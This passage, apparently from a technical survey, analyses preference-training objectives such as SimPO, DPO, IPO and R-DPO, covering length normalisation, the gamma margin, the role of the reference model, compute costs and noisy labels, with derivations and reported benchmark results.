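Meng and colleagues argue that the average log-probability roughly matches the quantity that guides generation, whereas DPO's score depends on a reference model that isn't used during generation. Later papers, such as *MDPO* (2025) and *SLIME* (2026), repeat this reasoning.

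The argument fits beam search best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a beam-search score that divides the total log-probability by $|y|^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$, this is SimPO's score without the factor $\beta$. But Meng and colleagues didn't use beam search in their two main evaluations. They sampled at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.9 on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

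Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. A temperature below 1 therefore shifts probability towards likely tokens, and greedy decoding is the limit as $T$ approaches zero. This makes the average log-probability somewhat related to what the model produces. But both procedures choose one token at a time, without comparing finished responses or dividing by length, and a likely first token can lead to an unlikely continuation.

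A high average log-probability isn't a sign of good text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that human writing has a much lower probability per token than beam search output, and that models give high probability to repetitive loops. SimPO compares two given responses rather than simply maximising the average, but these findings make the average a doubtful target for generation.

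*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) argues that SimPO, like DPO, gives too little weight to the first tokens of a response, which matter more in token-by-token generation. Its method truncates both responses to the length of the shorter one before training, and it reports gains of up to 11.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 across DPO and SimPO. Truncation also removes the length difference between the responses, so the gain may not come from the emphasis on early tokens. When the lengths are equal, summing log-probabilities instead of averaging them changes only the scale of the margin.

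### What length normalisation prevents

The average is better justified as a correction for length. Meng and colleagues retrained SimPO with sums instead of averages and compared the models by length-controlled win rate, a version of the AlpacaEval 2 score that adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. With sums, the win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral-Base, a Mistral 7B model they had trained with SFT themselves, and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral-Instruct, the developer's instruction-tuned model.

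Swapping the labels on the running pair shows one cause. The chosen response would then have 40 tokens and a total log-probability of −36, against −20 for the rejected one. To give the chosen response the higher total without lowering the rejected one's, the policy would have to raise the chosen response's average log-probability from −0.9 to above −0.5, even though that response is already more predictable per token. Over many such pairs, the policy learns to give long text inflated probabilities.

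With the original labels, the summed margin is +16. Multiplying it by a $\beta$ of 2 gives 32, which reduces the pair's gradient weight to about $10^{-14}$, so the policy learns effectively nothing from the pair. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that in the model trained on sums, the average log-probability was still higher for the rejected response when the chosen one was shorter.

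A much smaller $\beta$ would keep such pairs active, so some of the damage may come from the scale of the sums. Scale is probably not the whole explanation, because CPO also uses sums and scored only 9.8% on Mistral-Base even after Meng and colleagues tuned its $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. However, CPO also has an SFT term, which may have affected its score.

Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between average log-probability and response length on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The SFT model's correlation was similar to SimPO's, so SimPO seems to have roughly preserved the existing correlation, while the other two objectives strengthened it.

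DPO falls in between because the reference model removes only part of the length effect. The reference-relative margin starts at zero regardless of response length. But if training raises every token's log-probability by 0.05, the summed log-ratio rises by 1 for a 20-token response and by 2 for a 40-token response. When chosen responses tend to be longer, even a small uniform increase like this lowers the loss.

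The correlations don't predict how long a model's own answers will be. On Mistral-Base, SimPO's answers to AlpacaEval 2 prompts were 26% longer than DPO's, even though SimPO had the lower correlation. Removing length normalisation made them another 26% longer, with long repetitive passages. On Mistral-Instruct, removing it made the answers 6% shorter, but the win rate still fell sharply.

### R-DPO: a penalty on length

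In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, where chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the dataset, and a smaller $\beta$ made them even longer.

Their remedy, R-DPO, adds a penalty of $\alpha$ per token to the RLHF objective. The derivation then runs as for DPO and gives

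$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta h + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty has a plus sign because length already explains part of the judge's choice when the chosen response is longer. That leaves less for the policy to explain, so the weight is lower. When the chosen response is shorter, the weight is higher. For the running pair, with $\beta$ = 0.1 and $\alpha$ = 0.01, the input to $\sigma$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the weight rises from 0.40 to 0.45. If the chosen response had been 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, with the same $h$, the weight would have fallen to 0.35.

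The length term is an offset like SimPO's $\gamma$, but it varies from pair to pair. It changes each pair's weight in the gradient but not how the gradient is spread over tokens, so a 40-token response still gets twice the total weight of a 20-token one.

The penalty brought answer lengths close to those of the SFT model. It had no significant effect on overall win rates, as judged by GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers. Park and colleagues also report an improvement of nearly 20% on the dialogues and 15% on summaries among runs with similar answer lengths. They compared penalised runs with a small $\beta$ to unpenalised runs with $\beta$ = 0.5, so the gain comes from combining the penalty with a smaller $\beta$. Because the penalty controls length, the developer can use a smaller $\beta$ and move the policy further in other respects.

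*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the likelihood itself to separate the effect of extra length from that of content. It reports better performance than earlier methods, with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

### Length-normalised DPO in open models

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and divides each response's log-ratio by its length. This gives the running pair a margin of +0.15. With $\beta$ = 5, the usual value in open recipes, the input to $\sigma$ is 0.75 and the weight is 0.32. This is equivalent to multiplying the summed log-ratio by a $\beta$ of 0.25 for a 20-token response, 0.1 for a 50-token one and 0.0125 for a 400-token one.

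Meng and colleagues found that length-normalised DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.0% on Mistral-Base, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO and 21.5% for SimPO. This counts against the argument about generation, because length-normalised DPO still scores responses against a reference that plays no part in generation. On Mistral-Instruct, however, normalisation lowered DPO's win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, well below SimPO's 32.1%. Meng and colleagues point out that chosen responses were much longer than rejected ones in the Mistral-Base data, whereas lengths were comparable in the Mistral-Instruct data. Length normalisation may therefore help DPO mainly when the dataset has a length bias to correct.

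The variant became common through *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback with several objectives and averaged the results over a range of benchmarks.

| Objective | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
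| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT model, but it also had the most runs, and its scores varied by more than ten points. Its best run used one epoch. A run with three epochs and the same $\beta$ and learning rate scored 53.4, below the single DPO run, which also used three epochs. The comparison justified choosing length-normalised DPO for this recipe, but a wider search might have improved DPO or SimPO too.

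Later open models kept the length-normalised loss. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the Tulu 3 recipe with small changes, and *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the loss with $\beta$ = 5 for its 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, applies it to several other open models, with $\beta$ = 5 for all but the smallest. The paper also describes the DPO objective as inherently length-normalised, but the original loss is not. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats the two losses as separate settings, using summed log-probabilities for standard DPO and averaged ones with $\beta$ = 5 for OLMo 2.

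### Gamma and IPO's target

Meng and colleagues introduce $\gamma$ to ensure that the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by at least that amount. When the margin reaches $\gamma/\beta$, the input to $\sigma$ is zero and the gradient weight is 0.5, the same as for a DPO pair at the start of training. Meng and colleagues nevertheless describe IPO's target as similar, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes SimPO's strong push as lasting until the margin reaches $\gamma/\beta$.

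The table gives the weight at margins of zero, one, two and four times the target, which for SimPO is $\gamma/\beta$ = 0.5 per token. The middle column gives the weight at the same margins without the offset.

| Margin | SimPO, $\beta$ = 2, $\gamma$ = 1 | SimPO, $\beta$ = 2, $\gamma$ = 0 | IPO, $\tau$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.73 | 0.50 | +10 |
| Target | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Twice the target | 0.27 | 0.12 | −10 |
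| Four times the target | 0.05 | 0.02 | −30 |

The offset $\gamma$ shifts SimPO's curve to the right without changing its shape, so the weight shrinks as the margin grows past the target but, unlike IPO's, never changes sign. For an isolated pair under idealised gradient descent, $\gamma$ adds about $\gamma/\beta$ to the margin late in training, but the margin still grows logarithmically.

IPO and SimPO also differ when judges disagree. If 80% of judges prefer the first of two responses, IPO's best margin is 60% of its target. With $\gamma$ = 0, SimPO's best scaled margin $\beta m$ is 1.39, which corresponds to the true 80%. With $\gamma$ = 1, it rises to 2.15, which corresponds to 90%. The offset therefore makes the agreement implied by the policy too high, whereas IPO's target makes it too low for large majorities.

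Meng and colleagues compare $\gamma$ to the home advantage in Bradley-Terry models of sport. The analogy is loose, because the home side is known before the match, whereas SimPO subtracts $\gamma$ from the score of whichever response won. With $\gamma$ = 1 and equal scores, the formula gives each response a 27% chance of beating the other. These can't both be win probabilities, because they don't sum to 100%, so $\gamma$ is better understood as a classifier margin. A larger margin often improves a classifier's performance on new data.

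### How large gamma is in practice

Dividing $\gamma$ by $\beta$ converts it to nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The weight reaches 0.5 when the geometric mean token probability of the chosen response is $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times that of the rejected response.

| Model | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma/\beta$ | Probability ratio | Weight at zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
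| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.95 |

Meng and colleagues chose these settings after tuning. They recommend a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 with a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5, but both Mistral values of $\gamma$ fall outside that range. The last row has the largest $\gamma$ but the second-smallest margin per token, so $\gamma$ alone is a poor indicator of how far apart the responses need to be. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the values of $\gamma/\beta$ correspond to raw margins of 24 to 160 nats.

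Removing $\gamma$ lowered the length-controlled win rate more for the model with the larger $\gamma/\beta$. On Mistral-Base, where $\gamma/\beta$ is 0.80, setting $\gamma$ to 0 lowered the win rate from 21.5% to 16.8%. On Mistral-Instruct, where $\gamma/\beta$ is 0.12, the win rate fell only from 32.1% to 30.9%, which is within the reported uncertainty.

As Meng and colleagues increased $\gamma$, the trained model ranked a growing share of held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The ranking test covers only responses written by someone else, so a model can keep improving at it while its own answers get worse.

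### Adapting or removing gamma

Because the best $\gamma$ varies so much between models, several later methods are designed to set it automatically or to drop one of SimPO's two parameters.

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the target and removes $\beta$. Its loss is a hinge, $\max(0, \gamma - m_{\text{len}})$, with $\gamma$ already in nats per token. SimPO's loss, divided by $\beta$, approaches this hinge as $\beta$ grows with $\gamma/\beta$ fixed. Every pair below the target has a weight of 1 and every pair above it has a weight of 0. RePO therefore lies between SimPO, which keeps increasing the margin past the target, and IPO, which reduces it back to the target.

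When Wu and colleagues raised SimPO's $\beta$ from 1 to 10 at a fixed target, its scores improved and then levelled off. RePO performed about as well as SimPO with a large $\beta$, even though 58% of RePO's training pairs had no gradient by step 400. So SimPO doesn't appear to need the small gradients it gives to pairs that are already well separated. The target still needs careful tuning, since RePO's win rate also rose and then fell as $\gamma$ increased.

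Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. Their method, $\gamma$-PO, gives each pair its own offset, larger when the policy already separates the responses well and smaller when it doesn't. They argue that ambiguous pairs are more likely to have unreliable labels. They report an average gain of 4.4% over other methods, and a gain of 6.5 points over SimPO in length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Instruct.

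RePO drops well-separated pairs and $\gamma$-PO emphasises them, yet both report matching or beating SimPO, so it is hard to accept either explanation. Sun and colleagues also offer a theorem that equates their offsets with label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain during training. But the theorem matches only the values of the two losses, not their gradients. Raising the offset strengthens the push on a pair, while smoothing its label weakens that push. The approximation also requires the change in offset to be much smaller than the margin, so it does not cover the ambiguous pairs that the method is meant to help.

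*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) learns the offset instead. It trains a discriminator to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, and uses the gap between the discriminator's log-odds for the two responses as the pair's offset. This removes the search over $\gamma$ but requires training a second model. The length-normalised version of IRPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than a tuned SimPO in three of four settings, for example 17.8% against 21.8% on Mistral-Base.

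*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) removes both parameters. Its loss is $p_l - p_w$, the difference between the geometric means of the two responses' token probabilities. For the running pair it is 0.407 − 0.368 = 0.039. The slope with respect to a response's average log-probability is $p$, so the push on the rejected response fades as that response becomes unlikely, without any logistic curve. The loss needs the averaging because with whole-response probabilities, the slope for the chosen response would be $e^{-20}$, and training would have almost no signal.

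Xiao and colleagues report that SimPER had higher length-controlled win rates than SimPO in all four of their settings, by 0.9 to 5.7 points. Their SimPO scores are identical to those that Meng and colleagues published. Jang and colleagues later tested both methods themselves, and SimPER scored 6 to 9 points lower than SimPO in every setting, including three with the same names and training data as Xiao and colleagues' settings. The conflict may come from differences in evaluation or in tuning, since SimPER still has a learning rate to tune. Its advantage over a tuned SimPO is not established.

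## What the reference model does, and training without one

SimPO and ORPO work without a reference model. In DPO and IPO, the reference model sets a separate offset in the loss for each pair of responses. It is also meant to keep the policy close to the model that training started from, but the loss enforces this only loosely.

### A separate offset for each pair

Write $m_\pi$ for the policy's raw margin on a pair and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference's. The DPO loss is then

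$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta m_\pi - \beta m_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term stays fixed during training, so it acts as an offset, like $\gamma$ in SimPO. For the running pair with $\beta$ = 0.1, the offset is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. SimPO uses the same offset for every pair. ORPO has no offset, but its SFT term separately rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely.

The offset cancels differences in probability that are unrelated to the preference, mainly those due to length. It also gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.5 at the start. If DPO dropped the reference, a pair with a raw margin of +12 would start with a weight of 0.23 and one with −12 would start with 0.77. Training would then concentrate on pairs with long chosen responses, which is why SimPO needs length normalisation.

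Meng and colleagues tested whether DPO also benefits from a constant $\gamma$. Adding it barely changed the length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base (15.1% to 15.2%) and lowered it on Mistral-Instruct (26.8% to 23.0%). They suggest that DPO doesn't need the constant because the reference model already provides a margin for each pair.

Whether a constant is a good substitute depends on how much the offsets vary. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found that the reference margin stayed in a narrow range while they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO. They suggest that offline the reference may mainly provide a bounded margin, but they plotted batch averages, which hide differences between pairs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, found many reference margins on both sides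 of zero among individual pairs in UltraFeedback. *AlphaPO* (2025) argues that SimPO's constant makes training more robust to noisy preferences. But a reference can also make training more robust, because it reduces the push towards a wrongly chosen response when it gives the rejected one a higher probability.

### Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly

When the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, the offset is negative, and the policy needs a smaller margin to reach the same DPO loss. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their example, $\beta$ is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1. The policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, but the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12, compared with 0.73 without the reference. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the two weights would be 0.45 and 0.52,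 so the effect is serious only when $\beta$ times the reference's error is large.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* gives the exact condition. If the reference favours the rejected response by $c$, so that $m_{\text{ref}} = -c$, the policy orders the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

This follows because the policy's margin reaches zero exactly when $h$ reaches $c$. The table gives the values at that point for the loss and the gradient weight, which start at 0.693 and 0.5.

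| Reference's error $c$ | Loss, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Weight, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Loss, $\beta$ = 0.01 | Weight, $\beta$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.48 | 0.688 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.263 | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.437 | 0.35 |

The paper concludes that even mild errors in the reference can make a correct ranking almost impossible to learn. The first row shows that an error of 1 over the whole response is easy to fix. But an error of 0.15 per token adds up to 30 over 200 tokens, and at $\beta$ = 0.1 the pair has lost nine-tenths of its initial weight by the time the policy corrects the error.

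Under IPO, a reference model that strongly prefers the rejected response can keep the policy from learning the correct order. The paper proves that if $m_{\text{ref}}$ is below $-1/(2\tau)$, a policy with zero loss on the pair orders it wrongly. Otherwise, a loss of at most $(m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$ guarantees the correct order. For example, with $\tau$ = 0.1 and a reference margin of −12, the pair's loss is 25 at the start of training and zero when the policy's margin is −7. At a margin of 0, the loss would be 49, so IPO penalises correcting this pair more than leaving it unchanged. DPO would keep increasing the margin, though its gradient would shrink as the margin grew.

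The paper reports experiments that trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia run it describes in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered training pairs by the time validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the fall in loss came from widening margins that were already correct.

They also measured the ranking accuracy of publicly released models, which is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. Most models scored below 60% on common datasets. On a dataset with several human votes per pair, Zephyr 7B, a DPO model, scored 42% with summed log-probabilities and 54% with averaged ones. With perfect optimisation on the true vote shares, its summed accuracy would have been 90% to 100%, depending on $\beta$. The reference offset alone therefore prevents few correct rankings, and most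 of the shortfall must come from training ending far from the theoretical optimum. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, scored about the same as Zephyr, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the policy's average log-probability misordered almost half of the training pairs that DPO's own reward ordered correctly. SimPO can't have this discrepancy, because its reward is the average log-probability. But when Yuan and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by summed log-probability, a Llama 3 model already trained with SimPO still misordered about 45% of them. SimPO trains the policy to give the better response a higher average log-probability per token, which doesn't ensure that the policy is more likely to produce that response as a whole.

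### Better ranking is not always better text

A smaller $\beta$ lets DPO correct more pairs, as the table above implies. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Mistral 7B SFT model on UltraFeedback with five values of $\beta$. They measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, using both DPO's reward and the policy's own probabilities, and evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.

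| $\beta$ | Accuracy of DPO's reward | Accuracy of the policy | Length-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

The reward's accuracy barely changes with $\beta$, while the policy's accuracy rises by 21 points. Of the five trained models, the one that ranks responses most accurately writes the worst answers. With $\beta$ set to 0.005, Tulu 2 7B, a model based on Llama 2, reached a ranking accuracy of 68% but produced degenerate output.

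*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found a similar reversal during a single run on Pythia 2.8B. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were close to their starting values. Later, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The authors suspect that increasing the margin too much damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. Misordered pairs alone are therefore a poor reason to drop the reference model.

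Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, which replaces $m_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, m_{\text{ref}})$. This keeps the offset only when the reference model ranks the pair correctly. Trained from the same Llama 3 SFT model with the same settings, HyPO ordered 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, against 55.9% for DPO, and judges preferred its answers 55.9% of the time.

Their main result, an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO, also depends on two additions: a reference already trained with SimPO and a constant margin of 10. In an ablation on two Llama 3 models, the method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points with the additions and 4.7 points without them. Clipping the offset therefore accounts for about half of the gain. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify label noise when a label is wrong and the reference ranks the two responses correctly.

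### How close the policy stays

A loss can contain the reference without keeping the policy near it, since DPO and IPO constrain only the margin on the sampled pairs.

Liu and colleagues found that after DPO, a small share of the tokens in the vocabulary had very different log-probabilities from those under the reference model, and that this share grew as $\beta$ shrank. Among common tokens, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability, and answers became longer. A change of −10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. A constraint on whole sequences does not prevent such shifts in individual tokens.

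Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the starting model for DPO and SimPO at several values of $\beta$ on Mistral-Base. Raising $\beta$ reduced the divergence under both objectives, more sharply for DPO at the high end. SimPO's divergence stayed fairly small, although its loss contains no reference model. Its $\beta$ can still limit drift, because at a fixed $\gamma$ a larger $\beta$ makes the gradient approach zero at a smaller margin. For both methods, smaller values of $\beta$ gave better win rates despite the larger divergence, and they suspect that staying close to a weak reference has little benefit. They measured the divergence on chosen responses from held-out data, so it may understate drift in text the policy generates.

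*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) also found that SimPO moved further from the SFT model than length-normalised DPO did. At their best settings, SimPO and both forms of DPO scored within 0.05 points of each other on average. Keeping the reference reduced drift in that comparison but didn't noticeably change the best score.

A more practical way to measure drift is to test what a policy forgets. Meng and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to test the Llama-3-Instruct models they had trained on the better-labelled data.

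| Model | Reference in the loss | SFT term | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 68.7% | 26.0% |
| DPO | Yes | No | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| IPO | Yes | No | 56.3% | 46.8% |
| SimPO | No | No | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| SimPO with an SFT term | No | Yes | 64.1% | 41.4% |
| ORPO | No | Yes | 66.7% | 38.1% |

DPO and IPO lost about as much mathematical ability as SimPO, so the reference model gave no visible protection here. The SFT term did protect mathematical ability, but it considerably reduced chat performance.

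Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's small divergence partly to a low learning rate, along with varied training data and the robustness of language models. In a separate test without worked examples in the prompt, the starting Llama model solved 78.5% of GSM8K problems. After SimPO training at a learning rate of 5e-7, it solved 77.0%, but at double that rate it solved only 57.4%. The same doubling raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 44.6% to 53.7%. On Gemma 2 9B, however, GSM8K accuracy stayed between 87% and 89% at every learning rate they tried, so how much protection a model needs seems to depend heavily on the model.

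### Stronger, weaker and moving references

The reference can be a different model from the one that training starts from. In that case, $h$ is no longer zero at the start, and the policy has to exceed the reference's margin on every pair. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B using two stronger models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, as references. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score over several values of $\beta$.

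| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference helped when it came from the same family. Mistral Instruct was the best reference for Mistral and the worst for Tulu, where $\beta$ values of 0.1 and below produced degenerate output. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference must be compatible with the policy. Four combinations are weak evidence for that rule, and Tulu's gain with Llama 3 was only 0.7 points. The best $\beta$ was 1 with a suitable stronger reference and 0.01 or 0.02 when the model was its own reference, so a developer who changes the reference has to tune $\beta$ again.

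*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) tested combinations of reference models. Ordinary DPO with a single reference beat nearly all of them, almost regardless of which model served as the reference. The paper proposes that the reference mainly keeps the text grammatical and regular, while the policy learns mostly from the preference data. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Tulu's failures, unless all the candidate references in the 2025 paper happened to suit the policy.

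*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) updates the reference during training instead. Its method, TR-DPO, either copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals or continually blends a fraction of the policy's parameters into it. Each full copy resets $h$ to zero and every pair's weight to 0.5. Copying also helps with misordered pairs. Under IPO with $\tau$ = 0.1 and a reference margin of −12, repeatedly training to the target and then copying would take the policy's margin to −7, then −2, then +3. The drawback is that nothing limits the policy's total distance from the original model, because the reference moves too.

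Yuan and colleagues included TR-DPO in their comparison on AlpacaEval 2. These are length-controlled win rates.

| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 22.6% | 24.9% | 27.3% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 35.1% | 36.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-Base | 24.3% | 31.8% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% |

A moving reference beat a fixed one in all four settings. It did worse than no reference on both Mistral models and slightly better on both Llama models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports another study, of a method called M-DPO, in which a moving reference also beat a fixed one. So a fixed SFT reference may be worsening DPO's results in some of the comparisons that favour SimPO.

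### An entropy bonus in place of an anchor

Removing the reference from DPO also changes the reinforcement learning problem behind it. Suppose the reference gave every possible response the same probability. Its margin would be zero on every pair, and the KL penalty would equal a constant minus the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The problem becomes

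$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

With a uniform reference model, DPO's KL-regularized objective becomes maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The optimal policy is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. The normalizing constant cancels as it does in DPO's derivation, so the reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses is $\beta m_\pi$, where $m_\pi$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the policy. A uniform reference makes random strings of tokens as probable as good answers, so it can't keep the policy near sensible text.

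Liu and colleagues tested this plain version, without length normalisation or an SFT term. On Mistral 7B it scored 12.8, against 16.3 for DPO, and its answers were twice as long. They also tried using the SFT model's probability of the response, computed without the prompt, as the reference. This kept answers close to DPO's length but scored 13.6, which suggests that controlling length is only part of what the reference does.

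The plain version worked best with a $\beta$ of 100, at which a pair's gradient nearly vanishes once the policy orders the pair correctly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites Liu and colleagues for the view that a policy without the reference model is prone to severe degeneration. Liu and colleagues' result is milder, because the tuned version without a reference still scored well above the SFT model's 7.6.

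Çağatan and Akgün extend the derivation to SimPO, which they describe as maximum entropy reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that length normalisation and $\gamma$ are practical additions that don't follow from the derivation. Normalisation breaks the derivation when the responses differ in length, because the partition function no longer cancels if $\beta/|y|$ replaces $\beta$. The theory therefore explains why a loss can omit the reference model, but not the particular loss that SimPO uses.

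They then tried the entropy bonus in online training, where the policy generates new summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model scores them. At a learning rate of 1e-6, Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all over-optimised, raising the reward model's score while the summaries got worse. Training with a KL penalty was stable at the same learning rate. At 1e-7, the smallest and largest models were stable, but the smallest did about as well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its SFT starting point with any entropy coefficient.

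Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how the two terms respond when the policy drifts. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back towards the reference, whereas the entropy bonus can reward further drift because it grows when the policy makes its own responses less likely. They trained each configuration only once, so the differences between model sizes are uncertain.

None of these failures occurred in SimPO, which trains on fixed pairs and does not search for new responses that exploit a reward model. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the data and the fixed $\gamma$ stabilise it, although $\gamma$ does not stop the margin from growing. Their results are a warning for developers who repeatedly generate new pairs from the current policy, because fixed data then no longer constrain training.

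### Compute and memory

DPO and IPO need four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference, while SimPO and ORPO need only the policy's two. The reference doubles the forward passes but less than doubles the memory, because it is frozen and needs no backward pass, gradients or optimiser state. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* says that the reference doubles both, which overstates the memory.

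In tests on Llama-3-Base with eight H100 GPUs, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO cut run time by roughly 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. A rough calculation gives similar figures. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so a DPO step takes the equivalent of about four forward passes and a SimPO step about three. AdamW in mixed precision commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the policy, and the frozen 16-bit reference model adds 2.

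The memory gap is avoidable. With fixed pairs, the reference's log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once, store two numbers per pair and unload the reference before training. Meng and colleagues note that separating the reference's passes from training would make DPO as memory-efficient as SimPO, though this wasn't standard practice. Precomputing saves no computation in a single epoch, because the reference still has to process every pair once. Over three epochs, it reduces DPO's work from 12 units to 10, against 9 for SimPO. These savings are lost if the reference changes during training, because every update makes the stored values out of date.

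## Overconfidence: noisy labels, over-optimisation and narrowed outputs

"Overconfidence" has three meanings in work on preference training. A model overstates agreement when its margin implies a higher preference probability than the share of judges who prefer the chosen response. It narrows its outputs when it puts most of its probability on a few responses to each prompt. It is miscalibrated when its stated confidence, or the probability it gives an answer, exceeds how often it is right. These problems can occur separately. For example, a model can imply a near-certain preference between two responses it would almost never write and still produce varied text.

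### What flipped labels do to the best margin

Suppose 90% of judges prefer the first of two responses, and an error in data collection then reverses 20% of the recorded votes at random. The recorded share is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. *ROPO* (2024) proves that DPO's best-fitting preference probability shifts in the same way, from $P$ to $P + (1 - 2P)\eta$ at a flip rate of $\eta$. Random flips therefore make DPO understate agreement, as long as the model gives similar pairs the same margin. DPO overstates agreement when the model memorises individual votes, including the flipped ones.

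Two common corrections build an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$ into the loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths each label by mixing in its opposite:

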